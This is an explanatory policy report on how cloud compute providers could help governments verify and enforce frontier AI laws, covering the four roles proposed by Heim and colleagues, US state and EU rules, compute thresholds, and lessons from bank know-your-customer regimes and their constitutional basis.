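# How compute providers could verify and enforce AI regulation for governments

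## Compute providers, AI developers and the rules that need checking

Compute providers are companies that own or operate data centers and supply the computing power developers use to build and run artificial intelligence. Since 2023, several governments have drawn up rules for developers of the most capable AI models. Under most of these rules, whether a developer is covered depends on how much computing was used to train its model. Providers already track that computing to bill for it, and they can switch it off. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) therefore argued that governments should enlist providers to help oversee developers by securing models against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules.

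### The hardware and what it does

An AI accelerator is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, which is most of what training or running an AI model involves. A data center houses large numbers of these chips and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. A cluster is a group of accelerators connected by fast links so that thousands can work on a single job. According to Heim and colleagues, the leading models in 2024 required clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators, and all the chips for a large training run had to be in one place.

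Building at that scale requires a large investment before any model exists, and large operators run chips more cheaply than small ones, so many developers rent. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), loosely called "cloud computing," customers access the provider's machines over a network and choose what software to run on them. Heim and colleagues exclude companies that sell access to finished models they run themselves, such as through chatbot subscriptions, from their definition of a compute provider. They do include companies such as Meta, which uses its data centers mainly for its own work, because a developer could otherwise escape scrutiny by labeling its use internal.

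Training produces a model by passing large amounts of data through it and gradually adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A big training run can occupy a cluster for months. Inference means running a trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. One answer takes very little computing, but a popular service produces answers around the clock. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield explained in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that training and inference tend to look different to a data center's operator, because a cluster that serves users needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site. The difference is now less clear because developers do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding the better attempts, and a cluster doing this spends a good part of its time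 on inference.

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. The figure that recurs in American law is 10^26, or a hundred million billion billion. An accelerator that performed 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of a leading chip from 2023, would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many. Ten thousand of them would need nearly four months, and longer in practice, since chips in a real training run work well below their peak. A compute provider would notice a customer using that many chips for that long.

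### What a provider can see and do

A provider knows who pays the bill, how many accelerators the customer has, what type they are, how many hours the customer has them for, and how much traffic passes in and out of the cluster. Heim and colleagues judge that a provider can probably use this information to tell a large training run from large-scale inference, and to estimate how many operations the run used, without opening the customer's files. However, these records do not show what data a developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test before release.

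Providers' control over access to compute matters as much as their ability to see how it is used. Because chips are physical objects, their owner can withhold them from one customer while serving others, which is much harder to do with data and algorithms. Only a handful of providers can host a frontier training run, and each typically serves several AI firms, so a regulator that works through them has fewer companies to deal with. Most of a provider's customers use far less compute than such a run requires, and the provider can rule them out from usage figures alone.

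The case for regulating AI through computing power has weaknesses, several of which Heim, Anderljung and Belfield list themselves. Some capable models need little of it. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts can, yet took fewer than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American threshold. Better algorithms and chips also keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability. How much this matters depends on whether a government is worried about whatever the most advanced models can do or about a fixed level of ability, such as competent help with a biological weapon. A few heavy users of computing will probably keep producing the most advanced models, and their providers will see them. But sooner or later a developer can reach a fixed level of ability with a job too small to stand out. The three also warn that intrusive monitoring can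 leak commercial secrets and give governments a tool for abuse, so they would confine it to very large purchasers.

### Regulatory intermediaries

Private companies in other industries already act as regulatory intermediaries, which means they carry out part of a regulator's work on the people or firms being regulated. Aviation rules, for example, require airlines to maintain a security plan, keep passenger records, verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding to anyone who commits certain violations. The government relies on airlines to apply these rules because they sell the tickets and control who boards. Banks do similar work against money laundering.

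A compute provider is in roughly the same position as the airline, with the developer as passenger. Unlike the airline, though, a provider may have a commercial reason to overlook violations. An airline loses almost nothing by turning one traveler away, but a frontier developer may be among a provider's largest customers, and the two are often business partners. Heim and colleagues mention OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google.

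### The rules on frontier developers in December 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026, and the other state laws follow its pattern. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

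A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers harm from a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If an incident puts someone's life in imminent danger, they must report it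 to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports, but the statute does not provide for inspections. Some information can reach the state without going through a company's management, because members of the public may report incidents and employees who work on safety risks are protected from retaliation if they go to the attorney general. Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report an incident but would not face these penalties for failing to do so.

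New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the current version in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). The matching Assembly bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same two thresholds as California's law and nearly the same duties, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the office identifying the company and its main owners, renew it every two years and help fund the office. The office can write further reporting rules. The attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

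Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes its scope and substance as very similar to those of the other two laws, apart from one addition. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must pay for an independent audit every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires one. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It assesses the company's internal controls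 and whether the company substantially complies with the law. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report and sends them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Most of the law's other provisions start on January 1, 2027, so for the first year Illinois too will depend on what developers disclose.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. When Heim, Anderljung and Belfield wrote in March 2024, three or four models exceeded it. As adopted that year, the act requires the developer of such a model to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission supervises these duties through its AI Office, and can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. That is a stronger power than any in the California or New York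 statutes, but the Commission, like the state regulators, needs to know that the model exists.

### Federal orders and the state laws

No federal law or order imposes comparable safety duties on frontier developers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement. A developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the order expressly rules out reading this as a mandatory license, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Officials finalized the details in August, but the White House had not published them as of September, according to CBS News's *White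 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The federal government has not overridden the state laws either, although the administration has tried. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) pointed out in late November that none of these is a statute. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state law.

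Congress has that power, and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that went to committee in July 2026, would use some of it. A new under secretary in the Department of Commerce would receive incident reports and license independent verifiers, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The introduced text would bar new state obligations on developers in risk transparency, incident reporting and third-party auditing, areas that include the Illinois audits. But by November Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, was calling for a version that would let more protective state laws stand, and Democrats take control of the House in January.

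### What regulators cannot check for themselves

The state duties depend on how much compute a developer used to train a model, which the developer knows but the state does not. Suppose a company uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a model but records 0.9 × 10^26. The recorded figure is below the threshold for a frontier model, so the company publishes no framework in California and files no statement in New York. New York can fine a large developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file, but the state must first find out that the company should have filed. The Illinois audits do not solve this problem, because the developer hires the auditor, and a company that does not think the law covers it will not hire one.

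Nobody doubts that the best-known laboratories exceed the regulatory threshold. Their claims about their models' risks and their own precautions are in doubt, but a compute provider's usage records do little to verify them. The records would be most useful for identifying a lesser-known company above the threshold, or a large run that a developer had not disclosed.

Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that oversight of frontier AI often relied on companies' reports about themselves, that companies had growing incentives to obscure the results, and that neither the American order nor the European act had worked out a practical way to spot-check them. State enforcement still tends to come after incidents have occurred. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over past cybersecurity incidents, alleging in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company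 had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. California's legislature did recognize the difficulty with thresholds, and SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, aiming for ones that parties other than the developer can verify. For a developer that rents its computing, the obvious outside party is the provider, whose billing system records the chip counts and hours. Neither the California statute nor the New York one requires a provider to check those records.

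## The 2024 proposal to give compute providers four regulatory roles

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues divide a compute provider's work into four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. The roles differ in how much the provider must learn about its customers and how much of that information reaches the government. To judge what was feasible, the researchers read providers' privacy policies and technical documents, and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

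### Securing models and keeping records

In the role of securer, a provider protects its customers' models against theft and attack. It guards the building, keeps the hardware's built-in software up to date, isolates each customer's work from everyone else's and runs the firewalls. The customer handles the rest, including which of its employees can access a model's weights. The provider doesn't need to give the regulator any information about the customer. The government would set a minimum standard, as the United States already does for data centers that hold medical records or defense data. Heim and colleagues judged that a careful provider and a careful customer could probably keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not hackers working for a state.

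As a record keeper, a compute provider collects and stores information about who its customers are and how much computing they use, without analyzing it. "Governing Through the Cloud" rates this role as highly feasible because providers already keep such records for billing, maintenance and catching fraud. Regulators could receive totals with customers' names removed, which would show how demand for AI computing is growing and who lacks access to it. Detailed records on a particular customer would stay with the provider until an investigation or court case required them. These records would matter most after an accident, such as an AI system causing injuries or large financial losses. Investigators could use them to trace who had trained the system and where, which would be especially useful if the developer was acting unlawfully, since it may not have kept such records.

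### Verification

The provider begins verification by comparing its records with other information, such as a customer's identity documents or the customer's account of its work. Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above 10^26 operations. A customer exceeds that figure in total but tells the provider that it trained several smaller models, none of which required notice. The provider checks whether the pattern of use is consistent with that explanation. If it isn't, the provider can ask the customer to explain and refer the case to the regulator, which investigates the developer.

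The regulator could also start the process by asking providers to go back through their records if an unreported powerful model appeared. Heim and colleagues compare this to a selective tax audit. They suggest that spot checks may be enough for less risky activities, while the riskiest may need continuous monitoring.

"Governing Through the Cloud" argues that providers could count the computing operations a customer uses. They could probably also confirm a large customer's identity, if the process was rigorous, and tell large-scale training from large-scale inference. But a provider could not establish what data a model was trained on, or whether its developer ran a particular safety test, without reading the customer's code or data. Trusted execution environments, protected hardware that can prove a fact about a job while hiding the rest, might eventually let providers check these things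 without that access.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) is a little more cautious than the 2024 paper. Ansari rates providers' billing records as usable now, but that rating relies on the 2024 paper, so it is not independent confirmation. Ansari rates methods for recognizing training runs as ready for use only on cooperative customers, because nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Identity checks need more engineering and coordination, because a customer whom one provider turns away can spread its work over several others.

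### Enforcement and reporting

A provider can enforce a rule before a job starts by withholding a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained any approval the law requires. If a running job breaks the rules, the provider could slow it, take away some of its chips, stop it or close the account. It would follow steps set in advance, which could include reporting the violation to the regulator. It could also write safety conditions into its own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a government.

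Heim and colleagues rated closing a customer's account as highly feasible, since providers routinely do it for other reasons. In 2024, a provider could not act against a single model, because it could not tell which model a customer was running without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider trying to stop one dangerous model might therefore have to shut down unrelated work too.

The roles depend on one another. A provider needs records to check a customer's statements against, and if it never checks, it can act only on what others tell it. Security depends less on the other roles, but they still depend on it, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run them at a provider outside the scheme, where its records and shutdowns don't apply.

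Even so, Heim and colleagues want to keep verification and enforcement separate. A government may have good reason to cut off a developer based on information the provider's own checks could never have revealed, such as intelligence from a law enforcement agency. A violation the provider discovers may call for a fine or a referral rather than a loss of access. Errors are another reason to separate the two roles. In published tests, software that sorts jobs by type made a mistake about one time in 20, which Heim and colleagues warn may be too often when the result is a report to a regulator. The same mistake would do much more harm if it triggered an automatic shutdown.

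Reporting to the government is a separate duty, outside the four roles. A provider can keep and check records without sending them anywhere, and under the proposal it would do so with most information. It would hand over data in response to a warrant, or when it had reasonable grounds to suspect that a customer had broken a rule. The exception is very large training runs, which a regulator might want to hear about routinely. Because the duties are separate, a legislature could require thorough records without giving officials access to all of them. Limiting what is reported protects customers' commercial secrets, but leaves the provider to decide what looks suspicious.

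The scheme would apply only to customers that use enough computing to develop or deploy a frontier system, whereas the US government's proposed rule of January 2024 would have made providers identify all their foreign customers, however small. With only a few companies to check, a provider could investigate each one thoroughly, and could even commission intelligence reports on a customer's ultimate owners, as banks do for their riskiest clients. Privacy law would also be less of an obstacle, because the European Union's data protection rules protect individuals much more than companies.

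### What the proposal leaves open

Heim and colleagues call their scheme a conceptual model rather than a finished policy. They think it would fail without agreement among countries, because developers could move their work to countries with looser rules, but they leave the international law largely unexplored. American providers would need new legal powers to halt a domestic customer's training run. The cost of complying could also keep small providers out of a market that a few large ones already dominate.

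Customers might evade the checks as well. A developer can disguise a training run as another kind of workload, but this wastes computing, and the waste might be enough to deter developers when a run costs tens of millions of dollars. Structuring, which means splitting a run across several providers so that each sees only a part below the threshold, is harder to deal with. According to the proposal, structuring would still be difficult for developers because each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold sits just above the largest existing models, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity and coordinate them without anyone noticing. This is a good argument for runs far above the threshold, but a developer could hide a run just over it by using only two providers.

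Providers could catch structuring by pooling their information. Heim and colleagues suggest a system for doing this confidentially but note that it might raise antitrust problems. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) adapts their method of counting operations to audits of cloud providers, and also concludes that the audits would probably need a shared platform.

Even a provider that performed all four roles perfectly could miss the developers a government is worried about, if those developers no longer needed large data centers. *Governing Through the Cloud* acknowledges this possibility.

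### Whether computing power still picks out the right developers

A compute threshold is supposed to sort models with little effort before anyone examines them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using training compute alone, partly because it does not reflect how widely people use a model. The report still concludes that compute may be the best available measure based on the cost of development, and lists as one advantage that data center operators may be able to verify the figure.

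Critics doubt that the filter works. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) questions whether a model's risk changes at any particular amount of computing. A later essay by Hooker, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, points out that the small model Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But a small model can still use a lot of computing if it trains on enough data, which weakens this evidence against thresholds. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that developers try to use less computing whether or not a law mentions it, because computing costs them money.

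Defenders of compute thresholds reply that testing every new model directly for dangerous abilities would be worse, because it would be slow and expensive. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that many startups could not survive such a requirement. A developer that can pay for a very large training run can usually pay for the tests too.

The best evidence on efficiency supports both sides, depending on which models a government cares about. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a test of broad academic knowledge. It estimated how much of each model's score came from training compute, methods shared across the field, the developer's own techniques and features of the particular model. Among the highest-scoring models,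 compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The training compute of the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, far more than any gain in efficiency.

At lower performance levels, efficiency mattered much more. The compute needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by a factor of almost 8,000 when Mertens and colleagues included smaller ones. They relied on outside estimates for large proprietary models, but the pattern held when they left those models out. Their main analysis excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When they added the ten for which they had data, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

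Compute thresholds can miss capable models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose weights anyone can download, rivaled OpenAI's o1 on some tests. The research group Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with a rough guess of ten times that for o1. R1 would therefore have fallen below both the European and the Californian thresholds.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing can keep up with them. These developers can invent better methods or copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can copy theirs too, have more computing for experiments, and can pay researchers more. Training on a stronger model's outputs helps the smaller developers most, and may cut the computing they need several times over. The essay tentatively concludes that this probably does not make up for a tenfold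 gap across a broad range of abilities, though savings on narrow ones can be much larger. That exception is a problem for regulators because expert help with a biological weapon is a narrow ability.

Somebody who runs a model with released weights at home has no compute provider to keep records or refuse service. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

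A provider within the scheme can still see the large training run that comes before an open-weight model's release, if the developer rents from that provider. Many of these developers are Chinese, so providers in an American scheme might see none of their training runs. For an ability that first appears at the frontier, oversight through providers may therefore give a government only months to prepare before the ability spreads beyond the providers' control.

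### Computing used after training

Reasoning models pose a further challenge because they generally perform better when they use more computing to answer a question. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times more inference computing and performs like one trained with 10^27. A threshold of 10^26 would cover only the larger model. In March 2025, Ord wrote in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this "threatens to break this entire approach." By October, Ord thought governments might need to adjust their thresholds but not abandon them, because larger models also benefit from extra inference and the gains eventually level off.

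In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared public test results to see how well inference can replace training. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to score 70%, while models with ten times the training needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla writes that cutting training tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference, although the post's own token counts imply about 14 times. At those rates, the thousandfold cut in Ord's example would require between 3,000 and 16,000 times as much inference, which is roughly consistent with Ord's figure of 10,000. The more important question is how far a small model can improve before extra inference stops helping.

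In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores leveled off for models from every period, and models with more training did better at any given amount of inference. These results support keeping thresholds, but newer models generally kept improving for longer before they leveled off. The data are also limited, since they come mostly from science and mathematics tests and the training figures for most closed models are estimates.

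*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that combines training and inference compute. A provider could supply figures for both, but a model's inference compute has no single value, since a user can apply 1,000 times as much to a hard question as to an easy one.

A provider will know if a company is offering long reasoning to millions of users, because that takes a great many chips. Someone seeking a single dangerous answer might use so few tokens that the job would barely affect their bill. Ord adds that many more companies can supply inference than can host a frontier training run, which makes customer checks and the monitoring of large data centers less effective. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, thinks the four roles could extend to inference, but providers would have to handle huge numbers of small, automated requests, and monitoring individual queries would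 intrude much further on users' privacy. Heim and colleagues limit their proposal to frontier-scale customers, which would exclude most of that monitoring.

Thresholds work better when developers use the extra inference during training. A developer can let a model reason at length, train a new model to reach the same answers directly, and repeat the process. Ord notes that this computing counts toward the European training total, but that the threshold requires oversight only once the developer puts the model on the market. A company could make large advances internally before then, though its compute provider could see the computing as it happened.

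### Where to set the threshold

The scheme also assumes that few customers will need close attention. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) assumes the same, because only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year. That holds if the threshold rises with the frontier, but not if it stays at a fixed number of operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 would exceed 10^25. Epoch AI also estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total, which would leave plenty of hardware outside the best-known laboratories.

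A government can keep the list short by raising the threshold as models grow, but this makes it easier for efficient developers to stay below it. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these developers but give providers many more customers to check. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, recommend raising the European threshold tenfold, to 10^26 operations. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, would require approval and oversight for training runs above 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of California's figure.

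## How banks check customers for the government

For more than fifty years, American banks have monitored their customers for the Treasury, much as compute providers would for AI regulators under the 2024 proposal. Banks verify their customers' identities, watch how customers use their accounts and report some of what they find to the government, which fines banks that do this badly. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed know your customer (KYC) checks for large users of computing power, an idea taken directly from banking.

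### What a bank has to do

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the Treasury require financial institutions to keep records and file reports. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers the act. Congress and FinCEN added the other duties gradually (FinCEN, 2026). A 1992 law let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' compliance programs, including a compliance officer, staff training and independent audits. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made the programs mandatory and added customer identification. In 2016 FinCEN added rules on finding out who owns a corporate customer.

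When someone opens an account, the bank collects a name, address, date of birth and identification number, and checks them against documents or databases. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Under the 2016 rule, these are anyone with at least a 25% stake and one person who runs the company. A proposal of November 2026 would specify what banks must find out about each owner, but no longer make them repeat the check whenever an existing customer opens another account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). Banks' ownership records have become more important because the Trump administration has eliminated most of the ownership reporting that American companies had to make to the government (Sanneh, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks'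 due diligence requirements*, 2026).

The bank then judges how risky the customer is and adjusts its checks. Federal rules require extra scrutiny of some accounts, such as those of foreign banks and large private accounts belonging to foreigners. The bank may have to ask where the money in these accounts came from. A compute provider might apply similar scrutiny to a newly formed company that wanted ten thousand accelerators.

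A bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing looks suspicious. Customers soon began splitting their deposits to avoid these reports. In 1987 the Treasury responded by requiring banks to add up the transactions they know a person has made in a day, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Splitting transactions to avoid a report, known as structuring, is also a crime, even if the money was legally obtained. A compute scheme would need both rules to deter customers from splitting their workloads to avoid reports.

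Banks must use judgment to decide when to file a suspicious activity report. A bank must file one, usually within 30 days, if it has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money, evades the reporting rules or has no apparent lawful purpose. It does not have to prove a crime or close the account. Federal law forbids the bank from telling the customer about the report and protects it from lawsuits for filing one.

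Banks may also share information with each other about suspected money laundering. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to do this under the USA PATRIOT Act, and over 65,000 suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year mentioned the arrangement, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Heim and colleagues feared that similar sharing might be an antitrust problem for compute providers.

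Banks take these checks seriously because they can be penalized for doing them badly. Regulators examine their compliance programs, and FinCEN can fine a bank for a weak program without proving that it meant to help criminals. In fiscal 2025 the agency imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties on TD Bank, the cash-transport company Brink's and a California casino. A compute provider with a frontier developer among its largest customers would need to face penalties on a similar scale, or it could make more money by ignoring the developer's violations.

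### Reports filed and money spent

About 335,000 financial institutions and other businesses filed reports with FinCEN in fiscal 2025. They sent in 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and 21.5 million currency transaction reports. Investigators and regulators searched the resulting database almost 64 million times.

Nobody has a good figure for what anti-money-laundering compliance costs banks. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) examined 11 banks, and a later GAO summary gave their 2018 costs as ranging from about $14,000 to about $21 million. These costs were about 2% of operating expenses at the smallest banks and less than 1% at the largest. Checking customers' identities cost slightly more than reporting. A much-quoted total of $59 billion a year comes from LexisNexis, which sells compliance services to banks. In April 2026, the Treasury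 was still planning a pilot survey of costs, and only among money services businesses such as check cashers, according to Orrick's *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026).

### How much crime the system stops

The official figures measure how often investigators use the reports, not how much crime the reports prevent. The most detailed figures come from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases they opened had at least one report on the main suspect, but only 11.7% began with a report. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) arrested 5,957 people with some tie to the reports. FinCEN does not say how many of them the FBI would have caught without the reports.

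Anthony (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, uses these numbers to condemn the system in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*. He estimates that the IRS opened 2,631 criminal investigations in 2025 and that bank reports started about 275 of them. The calculation is a little unfair because it counts only cases that began with a suspicious activity report, and including other kinds of reports raises the total to about 308. It also covers only the IRS, while 464 agencies have access to FinCEN's search tool. But even if the true number were ten times higher, there would be more than 9,000 reports for every investigation they started.

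Anthony's more important argument is that if investigators mostly consult the reports after they have a suspect, they could get a warrant for that person's bank records instead, and banks would not need to send the government millions of reports on everybody else.

Defenders reply that the reports provide leads as well as evidence. The IRS quotes Guy Ficco, the head of its criminal division, calling the data "often the first signal that something isn't right," but by the agency's own count, fewer than one in eight cases started with it. The 2020 audit found that more than 72% of surveyed staff at six federal agencies had used the reports in their investigations. In FinCEN's own survey, about 90% of users thought the data helped to identify new leads, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful. A stronger reply to Anthony is that investigators with a warrant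 still have to know which bank to take it to, and a national database can reveal accounts they didn't know existed.

Agencies can do that without collecting everything in advance. Under another part of the USA PATRIOT Act, they can ask thousands of financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for a named suspect. In fiscal 2025, agencies made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and businesses and got more than 64,000 matches. Heim and colleagues' record keeper would work in much the same way.

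Better evidence would require law enforcement agencies to tell FinCEN what became of the reports, which they have been slow to do. GAO found that FinCEN received only limited data on how agencies used the reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). A government starting a compute scheme could avoid this problem by recording from the beginning what each report led to.

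### Too many reports and too few accounts

GAO found that between 2014 and 2023, law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of currency transaction reports through FinCEN's portal. Part of the reason so few are opened is that the $10,000 reporting threshold has not changed since 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and at that level banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports. Banks have to prepare the reports whether or not anyone reads them, though an unread report may become useful if its subject is investigated later.

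A different problem with suspicious activity reports is that banks have an incentive to file too many. A bank risks a fine if it misses a money launderer but very little if it reports an innocent customer, so it makes sense to report when in doubt. The Cato Institute's *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* complains that the reports routinely flag seemingly innocent activity. A compute scheme would need heavy penalties to get providers to report their best customers, but those penalties would also push providers to report too much.

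The Treasury is trying to loosen the rules. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would protect banks that have properly set up a compliance program. Regulators could take certain actions against such a bank only for the most serious failures in running the program. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the department may also raise the reporting thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The overhaul was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or just weaker.

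Banks can also avoid risk by closing the accounts of risky customers. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) surveyed banks that served money transmitters, the companies migrants often use to send money home. Of the 86 banks that responded, 40 had closed at least one transmitter's account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. Some transmitters had not supplied the information the bank needed, and others cost the bank more to check than they earned it. GAO estimated that 80% of banks along the border with Mexico had closed accounts over such risks. Banks have also closed the accounts of charities that send money to conflict zones, which GAO found can delay humanitarian aid.

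Those customers could lose service without having done anything wrong. In a compute scheme, a small or foreign developer just above the threshold would be the most likely to lose service, because its fees might not cover the cost of investigating its owners. A leading laboratory would not face this risk, because it pays its provider far more than the checks would cost.

### Why the Constitution allows it

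The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures and requires a warrant for most searches. Banks, customers and the American Civil Liberties Union relied on it to challenge the 1970 act. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the act by six votes to three. The majority held that requiring banks to keep records was not a seizure, because the government still needed a subpoena or other legal process to obtain them. It also held that the reports on large cash transactions did not violate the banks' own rights, because a bank is a party to its customers' transactions and the rules required limited information. The Court did not decide whether the reports violated customers' rights, because none of the customers who sued had shown that they made a transaction large enough to be reported. Two justices whose votes the majority needed warned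 that significantly extending the reporting requirements would raise substantial constitutional questions.

Two years later, *United States v. Miller* settled much of what *Shultz* had left open. Federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery had subpoenaed Mitch Miller's checks and deposit slips from two banks. The Court held that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in them, because they were the banks' business records and he had voluntarily given the banks the information. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Congress disliked the result and in 1978 required federal agencies to follow formal procedures when they seek a customer's bank records, with exceptions for the reports banks must file.

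*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records from wireless companies without a warrant, and the Court held, five to four, that they needed one. The records gave a detailed account of a person's life, and because a phone generates them automatically, the user had not meaningfully chosen to share them. The majority called its decision narrow and left *Miller* in place.

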